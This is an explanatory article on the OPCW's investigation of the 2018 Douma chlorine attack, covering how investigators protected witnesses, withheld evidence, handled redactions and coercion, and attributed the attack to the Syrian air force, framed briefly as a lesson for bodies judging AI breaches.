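# OPCW attribution on undisclosed evidence, the Douma dispute, and what it implies for AI breach findings

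## What happened in Douma, and which bodies investigated it?

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, the worldwide treaty banning such weapons. In January 2023 its investigators concluded that the Syrian air force had dropped chlorine on Douma, a city just outside Damascus, on 7 April 2018, killing 43 people. They relied partly on witnesses and experts whose names the OPCW withholds, and on some evidence it has not published. By then two of its own inspectors had disputed an earlier report on the attack, internal documents had leaked, and Russia and Syria had argued for years that rebels staged the attack. The dispute is therefore about both what happened in two apartment buildings and how far outsiders can trust a finding without seeing all the evidence behind it. A body that policed an AI red line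 (an agreed prohibition on a specified AI behaviour or use) would face the same problem whenever it could not publish its evidence.

### The treaty and its organs

The Convention has been in force since 1997 and binds 193 countries, called States Parties. They may not develop, produce, stockpile or use chemical weapons, and they must destroy any they hold. When the OPCW (2023) announced its Douma finding, it said its inspectors had verified the destruction of over 99% of declared stockpiles. That figure excludes undeclared stocks, and Syria, which joined in 2013, turned out to have some.

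Chlorine is hard to ban outright because waterworks and factories everywhere use it. Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention therefore applies a rule called the general purpose criterion, under which any toxic chemical counts as a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and keeps types and quantities that fit that purpose. A cylinder of chlorine at a water treatment plant is legal, but it becomes a chemical weapon once somebody uses it to gas people. Chlorine's wide use also makes attacks harder to attribute. Sarin, a nerve agent with no ordinary civilian use, suggests an attacker with a weapons programme, but chlorine could have come from almost anyone. The case against a particular attacker therefore has to rest on other evidence, such as how the gas was delivered.

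The States Parties govern the OPCW and decide whether a state has broken the treaty. They act through a Conference, which oversees the treaty and reviews compliance with it, and a smaller Executive Council, which takes up particular cases of suspected non-compliance. The Council can bring the gravest and most urgent cases directly to the UN General Assembly and Security Council. The Technical Secretariat, the permanent staff under a Director-General, carries out inspections and reports the facts. If its inspectors have doubts about a country's compliance that they cannot resolve with that country, the Secretariat has to tell the Council.

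### Who establishes an attack, and who names the attacker

The OPCW set up the Fact-Finding Mission (FFM) in April 2014, after persistent allegations of chlorine attacks in the Syrian civil war. The FFM determines whether chemicals were used as weapons but does not identify who used them, a limit the OPCW (2018) stated when it announced the first Douma report.

The Security Council created the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism in 2015 to handle attribution, meaning a finding of fact about who carried out an attack. The Mechanism held the Syrian armed forces responsible for three attacks in 2014 and 2015, and the Syrian state responsible for the sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. It also held the Islamic State group responsible for other attacks. The Security Council did not renew the Mechanism's mandate, which expired in November 2017. When reports from Douma emerged five months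 later, the OPCW could still establish whether a chemical attack had occurred, but it no longer had a partner team that could determine who was responsible.

At a special session of the Conference, the United Kingdom and 30 co-sponsors proposed filling the gap by having the Technical Secretariat itself identify perpetrators in Syria. The Conference rejected all five amendments moved by opponents. On 27 June 2018 it adopted the British text by 82 votes to 24, with Russia, China, Syria, Iran, India and South Africa among those against, according to the OPCW's *Report of the Fourth Special Session of the Conference* (2018). SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, counted another 26 abstentions. Fewer than half of the OPCW's members voted in favour.

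Under the resulting mandate, in paragraph 10 of the OPCW's *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2018), the Secretariat could look for perpetrators only where the FFM had found use or likely use of chemical weapons, and only in cases on which the Joint Investigative Mechanism had issued no report. The Director-General established the Investigation and Identification Team (IIT) to do this work, and it started in June 2019.

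The IIT cannot convict anyone or rule that a state has violated the Convention. Decisions on violations remain with the Council and the Conference. Criminal cases are handled separately. The Conference told the Secretariat to preserve its information and share it with the IIIM, which the UN General Assembly created in December 2016 to keep evidence of crimes in Syria. The IIIM cannot hold trials either, but it builds case files for prosecutors and judges elsewhere.

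Russia has never accepted the arrangement. It argues that the Conference exceeded its legal powers (acted *ultra vires*) when it gave the Secretariat this task, and that the treaty duty to cooperate with the Secretariat therefore does not extend to the IIT. Supporters of the decision cite Article VIII, which allows the Conference to take decisions on any matter within the treaty's scope. The disagreement matters because a government that rejects the investigators' mandate will reject their findings however much evidence they publish.

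### The siege and the evening of 7 April

Douma lies about ten kilometres north-east of Damascus, in a belt of suburbs and farmland called eastern Ghouta. The area joined the uprising against President Bashar al-Assad in 2011. Government forces encircled it in April 2013 and besieged it for five years. In August 2013 rockets carrying sarin struck several of its suburbs and reportedly killed hundreds of people in the deadliest chemical attack of the war. By 2018 an Islamist group, Jaysh al-Islam, controlled Douma. The group had a record of shelling government-held districts and torturing civilians.

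The most detailed official account of the spring of 2018 is in the *Third Report by the OPCW Investigation and Identification Team*, which the OPCW (2023) issued on 27 January 2023. On 18 February 2018, the Syrian army and its allies, with Russian support, began a full-scale assault on eastern Ghouta. An elite unit, the Tiger Forces, played a leading part and had a helicopter squadron at Dumayr airbase, about 32 kilometres from Douma. By late March the other rebel pockets had fallen. Douma held out, with about 70,000 people still inside, while a Russian general mediated talks and the bombing paused for ten days. The talks collapsed on 6 April. Airstrikes resumed the same day, and observers logged 28 helicopter take-offs from Dumayr.

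Reports of a gas attack spread on social media on the evening of 7 April. Early reports conflicted. Some described one attack at about 16:00 and another at about 19:30; some named chlorine, others sarin, others both; estimates of the dead ranged from 40 to 70. Videos showed bodies on the floors of an apartment building and people receiving treatment in a hospital. Yellow gas cylinders were found in two buildings, which investigators call Location 2 and Location 4. At Location 2, a three-storey block with people inside, the cylinder lay on the rooftop floor beside a hole in the concrete. At Location 4, where nobody was living at the time, the cylinder lay on a bed in an apartment under a broken roof.

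The IIT places all 43 deaths at Location 2. Fernando Arias, the OPCW's Director-General, later told the Security Council that some people there had gone down to the basement to escape the conventional bombing. Others realised there was gas and, knowing it was heavier than air, climbed towards the roof, where the cylinder was venting. Both places were lethal, according to UN News' *‘Reasonable grounds’ to believe Syrian Government was behind deadly chlorine gas attack*.

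Jaysh al-Islam negotiated its surrender the next morning. Insiders told the IIT that the gas's effect on civilians, together with threats of more shelling, strongly influenced that decision. Their account is relevant to motive because Syria and Russia have argued that a chemical attack would have been pointless for a side already winning. The insiders are anonymous, though, so readers have to take the IIT's word for their position and reliability.

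Syria immediately denied the attack and accused Jaysh al-Islam's media wing of fabricating it. Russian officers visited Location 2 on 9 April, and Russia's military announced that it had found no trace of chemical weapons and no casualties. In the early hours of 14 April, the United States, the United Kingdom and France bombed a research centre near Damascus and a military site near Homs in retaliation. The FFM entered Syria that same day, and no inspector had yet reached Douma, so its findings would also affect how the strikes were judged.

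### Two weeks' delay

The FFM sent nine inspectors and two interpreters, with Syria's formal agreement and a Russian pledge to help. Getting from Damascus to Douma took them another week. Syrian and Russian officers cited the risk of mines, explosives and sleeper cells, and the UN's security staff agreed. On 18 April a UN reconnaissance party met a hostile crowd, gunfire and a hand grenade at Location 2. The inspectors entered Douma on 21 April, with Russian Military Police guarding them, and made four more trips over the next ten days.

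Because of the delay, some evidence was permanently lost. Families had buried the dead, so the team examined no bodies, and it obtained no autopsy records. Syrian officials also declined to open some locked apartments at Location 2, saying they had no authority to force the doors. By then, Syria and its ally had controlled both sites for more than a week. The team took its own samples at both sites in the presence of Syrian representatives, who received a portion of each. All of this is in the OPCW's *Report of the Fact-Finding Mission Regarding the Incident of Alleged Use* (2019). A second group of inspectors interviewed witnesses in a neighbouring country and took or received further samples there.

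On 25 April the OPCW (2018) disclosed that the Russian delegation planned to present Syrian witnesses at a briefing in The Hague the next day. The Secretariat had asked that the FFM interview them first and that the briefing wait until the mission was over, but Russia went ahead. The witnesses, among them an 11-year-old boy called Hassan Diab, told reporters that there had been no chemical attack. After Assad's fall the journalist Chloe Hadjimatheou found Diab in Douma and reported in *The Observer* that he had lied under compulsion. Lucas (2026) reprinted part of the story in *Now and Then*. Diab now lives under a government that came to power by overthrowing Assad, so his new account also needs corroboration. But his reversal shows that a witness's public statement may be worth little while the accused party controls the town where the witness lives.

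### What the investigators concluded

The FFM's Interim Report of 6 July 2018 stated that laboratories had found no nerve agents but had found various chlorinated organic chemicals at two sites, and that the FFM was still working out their significance. Its Final Report of 1 March 2019 found reasonable grounds to believe that a toxic chemical containing reactive chlorine, likely molecular chlorine (chlorine gas), had been used as a weapon in Douma. The IIT's report of 27 January 2023 found reasonable grounds to believe that at least one Syrian air force helicopter, under the control of the Tiger Forces, had dropped the two cylinders between 19:10 and 19:40, and that gas from the cylinder at Location 2 had killed 43 named people.

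The 2019 conclusions were weaker than those of 2023, a difference that is easy to miss. In 2019 the FFM thought it "possible" that the cylinders were the source of the chlorine. Its figure of 43 dead came from witnesses, and it could not tie the victims' symptoms to a specific chemical. It named no attacker, though many people remember that it did. Lucas, a professor of international politics, wrote in 2026 that the 2019 investigation had found the Syrian government responsible. Such mistakes may arise partly because the Final Report implicitly pointed to the government. Sanders-Zakre noted at the time, in *OPCW Says Chlorine Used in Syria Attack*, that independent analysts considered several details at the scene consistent with delivery by aircraft, and that the government side had aircraft but the rebels did not.

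The IIT closed those gaps without visiting the buildings, because Syria refused it access. It relied on the FFM's samples and files, new interviews and outside experts. Its standard of proof, "reasonable grounds to believe", is lower than the one used in criminal trials.

Ian Henderson and Brendan Whelan, two OPCW inspectors who had worked on the Douma case, disagreed with the Final Report. The OPCW refers to them as Inspector A and Inspector B. Henderson's objections were mainly about how the cylinders reached the two buildings, and Whelan's were mainly about the chemistry and toxicology. Both men's objections became public through leaked documents.

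### Timeline, 2018 to 2026

- 7 April 2018: The attack on Douma takes place. Jaysh al-Islam agrees to surrender the next morning.
- 14 April 2018: The United States, the United Kingdom and France strike Syrian sites. The FFM enters Syria and reaches Douma a week later.
- 27 June 2018: The Conference gives the Technical Secretariat the task of identifying perpetrators.
- 6 July 2018: The FFM issues its Interim Report.
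- 1 March 2019: The FFM issues its Final Report.
- June 2019: The IIT begins work, with Douma on its list of cases.
- 21 April 2021: The Conference suspends Syria's rights to vote, to stand for the Executive Council and to hold office. The trigger, as Asharq Al-Awsat reported, was the IIT's finding on three attacks at Ltamenah in 2017, not Douma.
- 9 July 2021: Syria notifies the OPCW that the two Douma cylinders no longer exist, which rules out any new examination of them.
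- 27 January 2023: The IIT attributes the Douma attack to the Syrian air force.
- December 2024: Rebels overthrow Assad. The new government begins to cooperate with the OPCW.
- 28 November 2025: The Conference adopts a decision on restoring Syria's position, the OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025).
- 9 July 2026: The Executive Council restores those rights by consensus, on a proposal from Qatar with 66 co-sponsors, as Abdulghany (2026), in *The Restoration of Syria’s Institutional Rights*, recounts. No other member had ever undergone such a suspension, according to Newsday (2026).
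- September 2026: The OPCW confirms that Syria has destroyed at least 42 aerial bombs, the first such destruction since 2014, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026).

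## How does the OPCW protect witnesses and sources, and who can see what it withholds?

The IIT cannot summon a witness, demand a document or ask a judge for a search warrant. It depends on people agreeing to talk, and many of those who knew most about chemical attacks in Syria had relatives living under the government they would be accusing. In the IIT's first report, on three attacks on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017, the OPCW (2020) wrote that reliable sources had described threats against people with knowledge of such attacks. In the Douma report, the OPCW added that those pressured there included nurses, other medical staff and first responders. The IIT therefore needs confidentiality to get evidence, and also owes it to the people who give that evidence.

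The IIT explains how its investigators find and interview witnesses, and what happens to the material afterwards, in the Douma report and its first two annexes. The annexes to the IIT's first report give more detail.

### From first contact to transcript

Before contacting a possible witness, the IIT assesses the risk to that person. If it has reasonable grounds to believe that talking would endanger them, it does not approach them, a rule it calls "do no harm". "Reasonable grounds" is also the standard the IIT uses for its findings, and it does not require certainty about the danger. The rule protects people well, but it also means the IIT never hears from some of those who saw the most.

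Human rights groups and other organisations often introduce witnesses to the IIT, which pays them nothing for this. These organisations must ensure that nobody has pressured the witness and give sufficient guarantees that they will protect the witness's identity and statement. The first report lists 16 bodies that the IIT contacted, from Human Rights Watch to the World Meteorological Organization, and says it leaves out any that did not agree to be named. One of the 16 is Syria Civil Defence, the rescue service known as the White Helmets, which Syria and Russia accuse of staging attacks. The equivalent annex to the Douma report has no such list, so readers cannot learn from it which organisations led the IIT to its Douma witnesses, or whether the White Helmets were among them.

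The IIT uses information from a person only with that person's informed consent. For Douma, it interviewed 27 witnesses itself and considered 39 statements that the FFM and others had taken earlier. It held a few interviews remotely, over secure links, but never relied on those alone because it considers in-person interviews better evidence.

The OPCW checks the translation of its interviews. An interpreter sits in on the interview, and the investigators write a summary. Professional translators later translate the full transcript into English, and the team compares it with what the interpreter said at the time. By 2023 the IIT was also conducting some interviews directly in the witness's language and producing the English transcript afterwards. These steps help because a live interpreter can easily make a time or the description of a smell less precise, and both were important in Douma.

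### Classification and storage

The OPCW's confidentiality rules long predate the war in Syria. The OPCW (1997) set them out in its Policy on Confidentiality, which it has since revised. The rules class confidential information as Restricted, Protected or Highly Protected, in rising order of sensitivity. Guidance from the OPCW (2008) quotes the two factors that decide the class: how much damage disclosure could do, for example to a country, a company or the OPCW itself, and how much advantage it could give whoever obtained the information.

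The mention of companies is a clue to the original purpose. The Convention requires countries to declare chemical plants and let inspectors into them, and manufacturers worried about their trade secrets. Treating member governments as insiders and everybody else as outsiders made sense for protecting those secrets. It works less well for protecting witnesses when a government is under investigation, because the accused government is one of the insiders.

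The IIT protects witnesses and sources partly by treating everything it receives from outside organisations and individuals as Highly Protected, unless there is a specific reason not to. This means nobody has to justify keeping a particular item secret. The drawback is that a routine technical report from an outside institute starts with the same classification as a witness's home address.

Team members get access to files only on a "need-to-know" basis. The files sit on a separate network that the IIT describes as air-gapped, meaning it has no connection to any outside network. Staff reach it through encrypted terminals, with permissions that depend on their role. The system logs each item's movements, and nobody can alter or remove the log. The IIT scans paper records into the system and keeps the originals in a safe.

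In its 2020 report, the IIT wrote that a few pre-authorised staff could delete records, but in its 2023 report it listed only permission to create, read and modify them. The OPCW does not explain whether it tightened the rule or merely shortened the description.

The air gap and the encryption guard against theft, and the log guards against insiders changing the evidence. But the log is useful only to people who are allowed to read it, which excludes the public.

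### Who sees what

The table shows how access to the Douma material worked when the report came out in January 2023.

| Reader | Can see | Cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| The public | The report with some names removed, including its methods, many photographs and the results of the modelling | The removed names, the identities and full statements of witnesses, the experts' names, the underlying files |
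| States Parties, including Syria and Russia | All of the above, plus Annex 4 with the redacted paragraphs, under the treaty's confidentiality rules | As far as the published procedures show, the witnesses' identities and the IIT's files |
| The IIIM, and courts through it | Evidence that the IIT transfers, under OPCW confidentiality rules | Anything the IIT does not transfer |
| IIT staff | The files their role requires | Files outside their role |

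The UN Secretary-General also receives the reports. In its covering letter for the first one (United Nations, 2020), the OPCW said it would deliver the classified annexes separately and asked the UN to protect them.

On Douma, governments as a group received only a little more information than an ordinary reader did. Some know more than the table suggests because they supplied information themselves. The authorities of 16 States Parties helped with the first report. But giving intelligence to the IIT does not give a government access to what other governments supplied.

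### What the redacted annex contains

In the public version of the Douma report, Annex 4 is a single page stating that the redacted paragraphs are Highly Protected and available to all States Parties. The OPCW seems to have published it in a hurry, since the classified document's reference number and date still read "XXX" and "XX January 2023". Syria had lost its vote in 2021 but remained a State Party, so the accused government and its main ally could both see the full annex.

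This is less alarming given what the OPCW removed. In the chapters on the siege and the military campaign, it withheld the names of rebel leaders, including those of Jaysh al-Islam. It also withheld the names of senior figures on the government side, whom Syria already knew, such as the commander of Republican Guard units and the head of the National Security Bureau.

In its first report, the OPCW took the same practice further and removed even the president's name from a passage about a command-post briefing that the Syrian state news agency had reported. A footnote gives the web address of the agency's article, so readers could easily look up the missing names.

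Redactions like these seem to reflect a reluctance to accuse individuals in public, which is reasonable for a body that is not a court. They do not keep the information secret. The first report explains that fact-finding bodies differ on whether to publish suspected perpetrators' names. The IIT decides whether to do so based on the information it has, keeps any list of names in its archive and may share it with the IIIM.

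Annex 4 is very unlikely to identify witnesses as well, though neither of the annexes on the IIT's methods explicitly rules this out. The first report describes its own equivalent annex as containing the paragraphs with the names that the public version lacks, and the names left blank are those of commanders and faction leaders. The Douma report refers to witnesses by labels such as "insiders" or "former pilots", which leave no blank to fill in. Giving Damascus a list of people who had testified against it would also contradict the "do no harm" rule. The witnesses' names therefore probably stay in the IIT's own files, except where the IIT passes them on to the IIIM.

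The redaction was careless. The OPCW named Brigadier-General Souheil al-Hassan, who commanded the Tiger Forces, in several paragraphs, including the one that puts the helicopter squadron under his direct command. Yet in a paragraph about the unit's ties to Russia, it twice blanked out the name of a brigadier-general whom Russian leaders had honoured, then printed in the last sentence that President Putin had congratulated "Al-Hassan". A few paragraphs later, it described a video, posted on the Tiger Forces' own Facebook page, of a brigadier-general ordering his troops to begin the operation in Douma, and blanked out his name too, though he is almost certainly al-Hassan.

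This harmed no source, because al-Hassan's role was public knowledge. But outsiders have to take most of the OPCW's handling of the hidden material on trust. Redactions are one of the few parts they can inspect, and here the redaction was inconsistent within a single paragraph.

The OPCW sometimes withholds evidence as well as names. The first report has a second classified annex, on the chemistry of the sarin used at Ltamenah. According to the public summary, the sarin matched what Syria's own production methods would yield, but only governments can read the full analysis. The OPCW says only that some of the information in the annex required the classification. A plausible reason is that a detailed account of how Syria made sarin would help others make it. The Douma report has no classified chemistry annex, and its argument about chlorine is in the public text, so outside chemists are better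 able to examine Douma than Ltamenah.

### The medics who recorded their own interviews

All these rules protect information once the OPCW has it. They were of little use to people whom the Syrian government had reached first.

In December 2024, two weeks after Assad's fall, two doctors and a nurse from Douma told the news agency AFP why they had denied the attack. All three had treated the wounded at the field hospital near the building where people died. *Syrian medics say were coerced into false chemical attack testimony* (Abou Rahal, 2024) reports that the security services summoned them to headquarters in Damascus. Hassan Oyoun, an emergency specialist, saw the investigator's gun on the table, pointing at him. Mohammed al-Hanash, a surgeon, heard that the authorities knew where his family was. The nurse, Muwafaq Nisrin, had family in Douma, which the government controlled by then.

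The three tried to be vague. Al-Hanash said he had been in the operating room, where nobody would have taken gas victims, and he blamed milder breathing problems on the dirt barriers around the hospital. Officials then made them repeat their answers on camera, saying the recording was for a committee working with the OPCW. The next day, state television broadcast an edited version.

*Syrian medics say were coerced into false chemical attack testimony* (2024), The New Arab's fuller text of the AFP story, reports that the three were among 11 medical staff whom the authorities had not allowed to return to Douma. They said they learned on 14 April 2018 that the OPCW's FFM would interview them at a hotel in Damascus, and they hoped to tell the truth there. But officials put recorders in their pockets or ordered them to record the conversation on their phones, so they repeated the official story.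 Later that month they travelled to The Hague via Moscow, expecting to speak to investigators behind closed doors, but found themselves at an open session for OPCW members.

Like Hassan Diab, the medics changed their account only after Assad's fall, and they have an obvious interest in explaining away what they said in 2018. But reports from April 2018 give their new account some support. Snopes (2018), a fact-checking site, collected reports by *The Guardian* and *The Washington Post* that officials were intimidating medical workers from Douma. Doctors told *The Guardian* that the pressure had grown in the five days since the OPCW team reached Damascus. Those doctors insisted on anonymity, which makes their claims harder to check, but they spoke when Assad was winning the war and they had nothing to gain. Together, the two sets of accounts, given more than six years apart, make the coercion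 very likely.

If the medics are right, the Syrian government had its own recordings of interviews that the FFM believed were confidential, so classifying the transcripts as Highly Protected would have made no difference. To protect the medics, the FFM would have had to interview them somewhere the government could not reach them or their families, and it had no way to arrange that.

Al-Hanash told AFP that he and his colleagues were glad their testimony had not affected the course of the investigation. He cannot know exactly how the investigators weighed it, but both the FFM and the IIT concluded that there had been a chemical attack. The IIT declined to count the threats against witnesses as evidence of who was responsible. This was fair to Syria, since a government might intimidate witnesses for reasons other than guilt, but it also meant that intimidating them did not hurt Syria in the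 findings.

The IIT learned that some people who left Douma after the surrender had destroyed or abandoned potential evidence because they feared that soldiers would search them on the way out.

### A break-in attempt and a misleading leak

As a member, Russia had a right to read classified OPCW documents, but it also tried to get material it had no right to see. On 13 April 2018, the day before the FFM entered Syria, Dutch military intelligence caught four Russian officers next to the OPCW's headquarters in The Hague with equipment for breaking into its wifi. The Netherlands expelled them and made the case public that October. Russia called the trip routine. Al-Bab's *Denying the Obvious*, an online account that covers the pressure on the OPCW in those years, reports that Russian agents had also been spying on a laboratory in Spiez, Switzerland, which analyses samples for the OPCW.

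The IIT did not yet exist at the time. A wifi attack of this kind could not have reached the air-gapped network the IIT later set up, which is the practical argument for accepting its inconvenience. An air gap does not stop insiders from leaking, though. The Douma documents that became public in 2019 came from within the organisation, and the OPCW (2020) held an inquiry into breaches of confidentiality.

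A different attack, in which the Spiez laboratory also analysed samples, shows what can go wrong when part of a confidential record becomes public. In March 2018, somebody poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter with a nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury. Britain blamed Russia. The OPCW collected samples and sent them to laboratories it had tested and approved, including Spiez. According to Al-Bab, Russia secretly obtained a copy of the Spiez report, and Sergei Lavrov, the Russian foreign minister, quoted from it in public.

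On 14 April 2018, Lavrov claimed that Spiez had found BZ, a chemical that incapacitates people but does not usually kill them. He said that Western armies had held BZ and that Russia had not. To anyone who heard only this, it looked as though Britain had accused the wrong country and the OPCW had covered it up.

The OPCW checks its laboratories by sending them control samples, prepared by its own laboratory, along with the real ones. A positive control contains a chemical that the OPCW has deliberately added, and a negative control should contain nothing of interest. If a laboratory misses the first or reports something in the second, the OPCW knows not to rely on its other results. Ahmet Üzümcü, then the Director-General, told the Executive Council four days after Lavrov's speech that a precursor of BZ (an ingredient for making it) had been in the control sample and had nothing to do with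 the material from Salisbury.

So the finding that Lavrov quoted was based on a real laboratory result, and the Spiez laboratory had passed its test by detecting the chemical. His audience did not know where the sample came from, and the laboratory could not tell them because the confidentiality rules allowed only the OPCW to comment. For four days, the OPCW's secrecy helped Lavrov, who had broken it. To correct the record, the OPCW then had to reveal part of a quality check that it would normally keep confidential.

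This is a reason to be cautious about any single document leaked from a confidential investigation, even an authentic one. The same caution applies to the OPCW's own publications, because it chooses which parts of its record to release and readers cannot see the rest.

### The price of anonymity

The IIT consulted ten experts and specialists on Douma but identifies them only by field, such as toxicology, missile trajectories or munitions. Outsiders cannot look up their qualifications or employers, check whether they had already taken sides on Syria, or ask why they chose one assumption over another. Experts might reasonably fear harassment or pressure from a hostile government, but the case for hiding their names is weaker than it is for a nurse with family in Douma. A court would normally expect to know who an expert witness is and to let the other side question them.

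The IIT tried to make up for this by having people work on the same question separately. It considered two models of how the gas spread, developed independently by different modellers. Two outside institutions ran cylinder-drop trials, and one of the three munitions specialists worked apart from the other two. An answer that separate teams reach is less likely to result from one person's mistake. But the IIT selected all of them, and readers have to take its word that they were independent.

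Witness accounts are harder to check than calculations, which another engineer can rerun. The Douma report often describes a claim as "credible information" without giving further detail. In one passage, at least two unnamed sources say that al-Hassan asked for chlorine munitions on the evening of the attack and that Major-General Jamil Hassan, the head of Air Force Intelligence, passed on the request. The IIT then explains that it could not corroborate this account well enough and did not rely on it. That decision was careful, but the OPCW still published a grave allegation against two named men. The allegation supports none of the report's findings, and neither the men nor anyone else outside the process can question the sources.

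Anonymity also hides how representative the witnesses are. The "do no harm" rule kept the IIT away from people it thought the government might punish, and Syria refused to let the team in. This must have skewed the evidence towards people who had left government territory, many of whom had good reason to hate Assad. Only five of the 66 witnesses were women. A Russian or Syrian official would say that the IIT had listened to one side of a civil war. The IIT's defenders would rightly reply that Syria caused the imbalance by threatening witnesses and shutting investigators out. But without names or biographies, outsiders still cannot estimate how large the imbalance is.

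The OPCW has been more open about its methods. In the OPCW's *IIT Coordinator's Remarks on the First Report* (2020), the head of the team said the team had sent every member state two papers describing how it works and had answered questions about them. Outsiders can use such papers to judge whether the procedures are sound, but not to check whether the team followed them in a particular interview. Claims in the Douma report that rest only on witness accounts therefore deserve less confidence than those also supported by photographs, samples or measurements.

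## How did investigators attribute the attack without publishing all their evidence?

The IIT withheld its witness statements on Douma and did not identify who had compiled its records of helicopter flights, but it published its reasoning at length. Readers can follow how it traced the two gas cylinders to one airbase, see which steps depend on unpublished evidence, and consider how much of the finding would hold without that evidence.

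### The standard of proof

The IIT defined "reasonable grounds to believe" in its first report, which the OPCW issued in April 2020. The team names a perpetrator only if it has a "sufficient and reliable body of information" that fits with the other information it holds. That body of information must also "allow an ordinarily prudent person to reasonably believe" that the person or entity was involved.

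In a footnote, the IIT likens this standard to "reasonable suspicion". It also cites the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court. The court's judges can issue an arrest warrant if there are reasonable grounds to believe that somebody has committed a crime, but they need proof beyond reasonable doubt to convict. The IIT describes its standard as consistent with those in criminal prosecutions, but it roughly matches only the one for arrest and is well short of the one for conviction.

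The definition also doesn't settle how confident investigators must be. The European Court of Human Rights, which the IIT also cites, requires facts that would satisfy an objective observer that a person "may have committed" an offence, while the IIT writes that an objective observer would conclude that a violation "was committed". These are different degrees of confidence, and the IIT attaches no percentage to either. UN inquiries into Darfur, North Korea and Myanmar used similar standards, however, so the OPCW did not invent a low bar for Syria.

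"Reasonable grounds" is a minimum standard, and the IIT may be much more confident than the standard requires. That seems to be true of Douma, where the team wrote that by the end it could not identify any other plausible explanation. But the IIT uses the same phrase for claims of very different strength. It had reasonable grounds to believe, from laboratory results, that chlorine came from the cylinders. It also had reasonable grounds to believe, largely from unnamed sources, that Brigadier-General al-Hassan directly commanded the helicopters at Dumayr. Readers have to work out for themselves that the chlorine claim is firmer.

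### Findings of fact, not verdicts

The IIT calls its conclusions findings of fact. In the Douma report, the OPCW explains that a factual finding connects an act to a person or body, while a legal finding determines whether the act was wrongful and what the consequences are. The conclusion that a Syrian helicopter dropped chlorine on an apartment building is a factual finding, whereas a conclusion that Syria thereby broke the Convention would be a legal one.

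The IIT's mandate made this distinction awkward because it required the team to identify "perpetrators". The team noted that the word suggests criminal guilt in five of the treaty's six languages, while the Arabic text refers to those who used chemical weapons. It chose to use the word without the criminal sense, to mean any person, group or government directly or indirectly involved.

The split makes sense because the IIT holds no hearings and nobody cross-examines its witnesses, so it would be a poor court. But the Convention bans the use of chemical weapons under any circumstances, so once governments accept that a state's air force dropped chlorine on people, they have little left to decide legally. The Trench's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*, a blog post on the first IIT report, described the report as the Secretariat's first formal charge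 that a member had broken the ban on use.

The Executive Council took up that report in July 2020 and adopted a decision on Syria the same week. The Conference suspended Syria's voting rights nine months later. The OPCW had given the governments that voted for the suspension only the report's public text and its classified annexes. They were willing to punish Syria on facts that the IIT had established to roughly the standard for an arrest warrant.

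### Testing rival explanations

For Douma, the IIT started with four possibilities:

- Somebody prepared chemical weapons elsewhere, brought them to the site and used them there.
- An aircraft dropped them.
- Somebody launched or spread them in another way, for example with improvised artillery.
- No chemical attack took place, and somebody planted chemicals later to blame one side.

For each of these, the team also considered whether commanders had ordered the operation or a rogue unit had acted alone.

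Releasing real chlorine to frame an enemy would count as using a chemical weapon, so the IIT could have named rebels as the perpetrators if the evidence had pointed to them. Russia did not believe the team would ever do so. In a letter that the United Nations circulated in 2020, it called the first report's conclusions "entirely predictable", given the tasks that the team's founders had assigned it. The IIT has since blamed a non-state group, Islamic State, for a mustard gas attack. This is weak evidence against the idea that the team can only accuse Damascus, because no government would have defended Islamic State.

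A narrower and stronger objection is that the IIT takes the FFM's finding of a chemical attack as its starting point. Anyone who thinks the FFM got Douma wrong could fairly complain that the second investigation assumed the first one's conclusion. In practice, the IIT reopened the question. It kept "no chemical attack" as a possibility, commissioned new laboratory work and brought in specialists who had not worked on the case.

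The IIT soon concentrated on two explanations, an air drop and staging. To stage the attack, rebels might have placed the cylinders by hand next to existing holes, dropped them from a taller building, splashed bleach around the rooms or carried in the bodies of people who had died elsewhere. Each version should have left traces. A cylinder carried upstairs should not have the dents of one dropped from an aircraft, and bleach should not spread through a building as a gas does. The IIT concluded that the physical, chemical and medical evidence, which later sections examine, fitted an air drop but not staging.

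The team also looked for direct evidence of staging, such as videos, satellite images or intercepted messages, and reported finding nothing reliable. It asked Syria for information in December 2021 and Russia in January 2022. In 2018 the Russian foreign minister had spoken of "irrefutable evidence" that the attack was staged. Russia's reply contained no evidence and repeated its claim that the team had no legal authority. Syria did not reply.

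Santiago Oñate, the head of the IIT, told diplomats in New York that the team had drawn no inference from Syria's refusal to cooperate (Oñate, 2023, *Briefing to the Members of the United Nations Security Council*). This was generous, because Syria and Russia had controlled both buildings since mid-April 2018 and so were the governments best placed to find signs of staging. They could publish what they had without accepting the IIT's authority.

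### How much evidence, and how much of it was new

The OPCW says the IIT reviewed over 19,000 files on Douma and data on 70 samples, in addition to the 66 witness statements and the advice of ten outside experts. Readers can infer little about the quality of the evidence from these numbers, since a file might be a laboratory report or a blurred photograph.

The IIT also reused much of the FFM's evidence. All but one of the 70 samples came from the FFM, and only 27 of the witnesses were the IIT's own. Its report is therefore best understood as a re-examination of that evidence, with more tests and different specialists, and not as a separate investigation that agreed with the FFM.

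The IIT's use of different specialists does add value. It put the same question to separate experts and tried to keep them from influencing one another. For example, it chose a toxicologist who had never assessed the incident and provided anonymised accounts from 55 people, partly to reduce bias. A newcomer had a fair chance of noticing if the FFM had misread the symptoms, but was much less likely to catch a witness who had lied to the FFM, because the same false statement would be in the file.

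### From two cylinders to one airbase

The IIT's experts on munitions and trajectories concluded that a helicopter had dropped both cylinders. The remaining question was whose helicopter it was.

The team first established when the attack happened. Based on 14 witness statements, it placed the attack between 19:10 and 19:40, just after sunset. Elsewhere, the report cites the same 14 statements for a window that ends at 19:38. The difference is small, but 19:10 and 19:38 are also the exact times of the first and last helicopter sightings in that window. The IIT may have trimmed the witnesses' estimates to match the flight records. If it did, the agreement between the two is slightly weaker evidence than it appears.

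The IIT calls those records "flight observation data" and does not identify who made them. Its first report describes networks of aircraft "spotters", run by civilians and armed groups in areas outside government control, who watched airbases, listened to pilots' radio traffic and warned people in the areas under threat. Sensors and computer predictions supplemented the human observers. The Douma report mentions spotters again, and they probably supplied at least some of the flight data. Spotters were hardly neutral, but they had a strong reason to be accurate because people relied on their warnings to decide whether to take shelter.

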